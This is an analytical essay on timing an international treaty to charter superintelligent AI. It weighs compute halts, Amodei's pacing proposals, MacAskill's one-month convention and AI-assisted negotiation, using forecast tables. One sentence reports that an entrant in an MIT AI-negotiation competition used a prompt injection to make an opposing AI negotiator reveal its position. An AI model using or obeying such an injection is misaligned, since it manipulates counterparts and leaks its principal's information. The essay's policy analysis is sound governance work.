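Slowing AI by a year or two would do little for a chartering treaty if superhuman AI researchers would otherwise arrive in 2027, though it would help more if the deadline falls in the 2030s. A five-year slowdown would greatly improve the odds, but governments would first have to agree to it. Treaty-making could also go faster, but much of the delay comes from governments not wanting a deal yet, which better drafting would not change.

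### How a halt would move the deadline

Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence until it can be built safely, which they think could take decades. Their draft agreement would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as many. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

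The draft also restricts research, because a limit on computing power does not stop AI from improving. Finke (2026) likewise argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better algorithms and training data can improve AI without more computing power. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), developers have increased the computing used in leading training runs by about 4.5 times a year, while better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together these multiply effective computing by 13.5 each year.

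If governments froze training runs at today's size and only algorithms improved, progress that now takes one year would take ln(13.5) / ln(3), or about 2.4 years. An AI that was five years away would then be about twelve years away. The delay would be shorter if techniques applied after the main training run also kept improving. Anthropic has informally estimated that these add another factor of three a year, which would reduce the 2.4 years to 1.7. The delay would also be shorter if AI sped up research on algorithms, as the forecasters with the earliest dates expect.

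Better algorithms would also make the limit harder to enforce. If they tripled efficiency each year, within three years a single chip could do work that takes 16 chips today.

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending the halt, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) and a globally monitored project to develop AI. Setting up such a project would take something close to a chartering treaty. Governments could therefore begin with the halt and make a charter one of the conditions for ending it. For as long as the halt held, they would not be racing to finish the treaty before transformative AI arrived.

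Finke sees two problems with this condition. Any state whose membership was required could keep the restrictions on everyone else in place by refusing to join the project. Governments also seldom want to create a body that could become more powerful than they are.

Finke recommends a shorter agreement that would limit computing straight away and give a new organisation up to five years to work out the conditions for lifting the limit. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose that period partly because the fastest-built leading data centre took about four months to construct, and members might need to respond to an outsider catching up. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice, and the departing state would have to give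 up or disable its large chip clusters.

### How much would a year or two help?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risks, if developers spent it on safety research. He proposes that companies keep training models but take longer to make them safe, with outside evaluators working inside each company to check that they do.

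In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation that would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

Amodei wants the time for engineers, but diplomats could use it too. The next table applies the earlier formula's assumptions to a treaty with a median time of eight years. It also assumes that the slowdown starts immediately and adds the same number of years to every possible arrival date, and that governments are certain to hold serious talks.

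| Median time to the AI milestone without a slowdown | No slowdown | 1 extra year | 2 extra years | 5 extra years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 years (superhuman AI researcher, AI Futures Project) | 0.5% | 1% | 3% | 26% |
| 2 years (superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo in August) | 6% | 9% | 14% | 43% |
| 5.9 years (first general AI system, Metaculus) | 37% | 43% | 50% | 73% |
| 23 years (AGI, Forecasting Research Institute's experts) | 88% | 90% | 92% | 96% |

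Two extra years help most in the third row, where the treaty and the AI are expected at about the same time. Allowing for Guest's 40 per cent chance of serious talks, they raise the chance that the treaty is finished first from 15 to 20 per cent. In the top row the treaty would still almost certainly be late. Five years, the initial length of Finke's agreement, would make a large difference in every row except the bottom one, where there is probably already enough time to finish the treaty.

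These figures leave out how the slowdown might affect the talks. Governments that had just agreed to slow AI might find the next agreement easier, or they might relax and put it off.

### Doesn't a treaty to buy time also take time?

Anyone who expects a charter to come too late has to explain why an agreement to delay AI would be signed in time. Guest's four-year estimate was for this kind of agreement, a US–China limit on dangerous training. On the AI Futures Project's November dates, it has a 4 per cent chance of being signed before a superhuman AI researcher arrives.

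The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) repeats the group's earlier argument that a moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply, and that many do not want to. Anthropic's conditions are nearly as demanding. The company thinks a meaningful pause would require several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

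Supporters of a halt can reply that it needs fewer governments at the start. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), so two governments could restrict about 90 per cent of it. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without global enforcement, would probably gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. Amodei's "extra year or two" therefore seems to require a pause by at least the United States and China.

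A halt also settles less than a charter does, and two governments can tell their own companies to stop before they sign a treaty.

Scher and colleagues describe one possible route, which they call hypothetical:

1. The American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. The two governments set up secure channels, tell each other about large training runs in advance, and exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems.
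3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. They turn these arrangements into a formal agreement and bring in other countries.

The new US–China incident channel resembles part of the second stage. The limits that would delay AI come in later stages, so starting informally saves time only if the two governments get through the early stages quickly.

Nuclear testing provides a precedent for stopping before a treaty is finished. In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing as their talks on a ban began. The informal halt lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. France, which had never joined the halt, tested its first bomb during it. The negotiators did not finish a ban in those years, so the precedent is much stronger evidence that rivals can stop quickly than that they will finish a treaty in the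 time gained.

A halt in AI training would also be harder to check from abroad than the halt in nuclear testing was.

The regress objection is therefore weakest against a quick, informal pause. If the median time for the two governments to agree on one were six months, the formula would give the pause a 70 per cent chance of beginning before a superhuman AI researcher arrives, even using the AI Futures Project's November dates. But the six-month figure is invented, and an informal pause is the easiest kind to abandon.

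Neither the US nor the Chinese government seems interested in slowing AI now. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress. Alberto's newsletter post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal and that Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei gave Chinese officials some reason to think so, since TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". He also raised the idea of a global pause while governments negotiated a common pace, but thought such an agreement unlikely.

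Amodei wants AI companies to set standards voluntarily because passing laws takes time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Such standards could slow the leading American companies somewhat, but they would leave Chinese companies free to catch up.

### A convention in a month

William MacAskill, the philosopher who co-wrote Forethought's study of Intelsat, has proposed combining a very short pause with very fast negotiations. Governments would first define a threshold for the start of an intelligence explosion. They could base it on AI benchmarks, investment and economic data, but a panel of leading experts would decide when AI had crossed it.

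The United States would promise in advance that, at that point, it would pause frontier AI development for one month and host a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal AI models. MacAskill expects the United States would still make the final decisions, because he doubts it would accept anything else.

The threshold for the pause could be set too late, when one country might already be too powerful to bargain with, or too early, when politicians might not believe that an explosion was near and AI would be less useful as an adviser. MacAskill also sees an advantage in turning a gradual process into a single event, since a date gives politicians and campaigners something to prepare for.

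He considers several objections to the convention:

| Objection | MacAskill's reply |
|---|---|
| The United States has little reason to stop when it is ahead | Pausing makes theft, supply cut-offs and military attack less likely, and leaders may fear what an explosion would do to their own power |
| The agreements would be worthless once the United States had all the power | It might keep its word anyway, and the treaties could include enforcement, such as a requirement to develop AI jointly |
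| The plan fails if AI improves within days, and is unnecessary if it improves over many years | He expects months or a few years, and governments could agree in advance on a pause that starts automatically |
| One month may be too long if the leader is barely ahead | He expects a lead of more than a month, but accepts that the plan could fail here |
| Rivals get another month to steal the leader's models | They may gain more from joining the convention |

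The reply about the size of the lead looks reasonable for now, since Finke puts the United States about seven months ahead of China. The reply about enforcement is weaker. A joint project would give other countries some control, but the leading country could still withdraw unless its partners held something it needed, such as chips or part of the model.

A month is also very short for what MacAskill wants delegates to negotiate. They would draft treaties on AI development, new weapons, resources in space, democracy after AI has replaced human workers and soldiers, and the rights of digital beings. Experts needed about four weeks to draft the two nuclear accident conventions, which were much narrower. Delegates could meet longer if governments agreed to extend the pause.

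One month would also cover only negotiations, and legislatures would still have to approve the results. Governments could apply some parts provisionally, but the United States could be well ahead before the rest became binding.

The largest practical difficulty may be starting in time. AI research is already speeding up, so an expert panel might soon decide that AI had crossed the threshold, but governments have not yet created such a panel or promised to pause.

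### Writing the text and the trigger early

Much of the work can be done before an emergency. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* predicts that the US president will have to make quick decisions about superintelligence using whatever proposals already exist, without the government first spending years building expertise. If so, a group that writes a workable charter now could have unusual influence later. Having a common draft ready would also save the years that earlier negotiators, such as those at the Law of the Sea conference, spent without one.

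Preparing to verify an agreement would help with almost any version of it. If inspectors had already practised on real data centres, a convention would not have to invent their methods. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare verification measures. It notes that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

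Agreeing on the trigger early is harder, because there is no shared measure of danger. The Korea Times reports that nine of twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model needs extra caution, but they have no common benchmark. A trigger based on tests could also go off when a model does well on them even though research hasn't sped up. An expert panel could correct for this, but a government that was ahead in AI would have a strong reason to dispute the panel's decision.

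Still, governments may find it easier to accept a trigger before they know who will be ahead when it takes effect. The two superpowers agreed not to claim territory on the Moon while each still feared arriving second. Countries that doubt there will be an intelligence explosion might also promise more, because they do not expect to have to keep those promises. Legislatures could approve a dormant treaty in advance, which would be one of the few ways to avoid waiting for ratification once the threshold was crossed.

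### Could AI speed up the diplomacy?

If AI becomes good enough to do years of research in months, it might also help diplomats with drafts like the one delegates took to Rome, which had about 1,400 disputed passages. It could translate proposals, find contradictions in the text, and search for packages of concessions that every government would prefer to no deal.

Early experiments are fairly encouraging. In a 2024 study, Google DeepMind trained an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, to write statements that small groups of people in Britain could agree on. More than 5,000 people took part, discussing subjects such as Brexit and immigration. The system drafted a statement from each group's written opinions and revised it using the group's criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators about 56 per cent of the time, and the discussions left the groups less divided.

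In a competition that MIT researchers reported in 2025, entrants wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held more than 100,000 simulated negotiations with each other. Friendlier negotiators tended to do better. But one entry did well at winning value for itself by using a prompt injection, a message designed to make the opposing AI reveal information about its position.

Neither experiment involved governments, secret intelligence or a technology that could decide the balance of power. The British participants only had to agree on a statement, and they gave up nothing by doing so. Chinese negotiators would also have good reason to distrust a compromise suggested by an American model, especially when the subject was control of American AI.

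*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that superintelligent advisers might help significantly but expects human thinking and institutional schedules to remain bottlenecks. It compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to people being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. It also cites the American rollout of COVID vaccines, in which a key meeting on one vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because regulators had to give at least 15 days' public notice. Faster analysis of the results would not have shortened the notice period.

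The next table applies this distinction to the eight-year estimate for a chartering treaty.

| Stage | Years | What AI could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before formal talks | 2 | Preparing drafts and studying their effects | Persuading a government to propose the treaty, perhaps after an election |
| Negotiation | 4 | Drafting, translation, finding compromises, designing inspections | Leaders deciding to trust a rival and give up power |
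| Ratification | 2 | Drafting national laws and answering legislators' questions | Hearings, votes and court challenges |

Suppose that half of the four years of negotiation is technical work, which is a guess, and that AI does this work ten times faster. The technical work then takes 0.2 years instead of two, and the whole process takes 6.2 years instead of 8. The chance that the treaty is finished first rises from 37 to 48 per cent if transformative AI is 5.9 years away, and from 6 to 11 per cent if it is two years away. This is slightly less useful than slowing AI by two years. Even if AI did the technical work instantly, the treaty would still take six years.

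The progress that would make AI more helpful in treaty-making also sets the deadline. Today's systems can check a draft, but one that could settle the hardest disputes might arrive only when there was little time left to finish the treaty. MacAskill's pause is meant to solve this by stopping development when AI is a strong adviser but not yet a threat. Nobody knows whether there will be such a period or how long it would last.

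### What haste could cost

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis, which lasted thirteen days. He thought that if the Americans had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

A rushed charter could contain mistakes that governments would have noticed with another year of argument. It might define the AI's powers too broadly, omit a way to remove its managers, or simply reflect who was strongest at the time. MacAskill accepts that the United States would probably dominate his convention, which would make the talks faster and the result harder for other countries to accept.

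Governments could try to correct these mistakes later, but the states that benefit from them often have a veto. Amendments to Scher and colleagues' draft would need consensus on an executive council that starts with only the United States and China, so either could block a change. This rule would make the treaty hard to weaken, as intended, but also hard to fix. At San Francisco in 1945, governments that disliked the great powers' veto got a clause in the UN Charter on holding a conference to review the Charter, but more than 80 years later, UN members have never held one.

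An expiry date would force a review, as Finke's five-year limit does for an agreement that restricts AI. It suits a restriction fairly well, because if members cannot agree on new terms, the restriction ends and they can develop AI again. A charter is different because the AI would still exist when the treaty expired. Governments could safely let a hastily written charter lapse only if they could still switch the AI off and had agreed beforehand on who would control it next.
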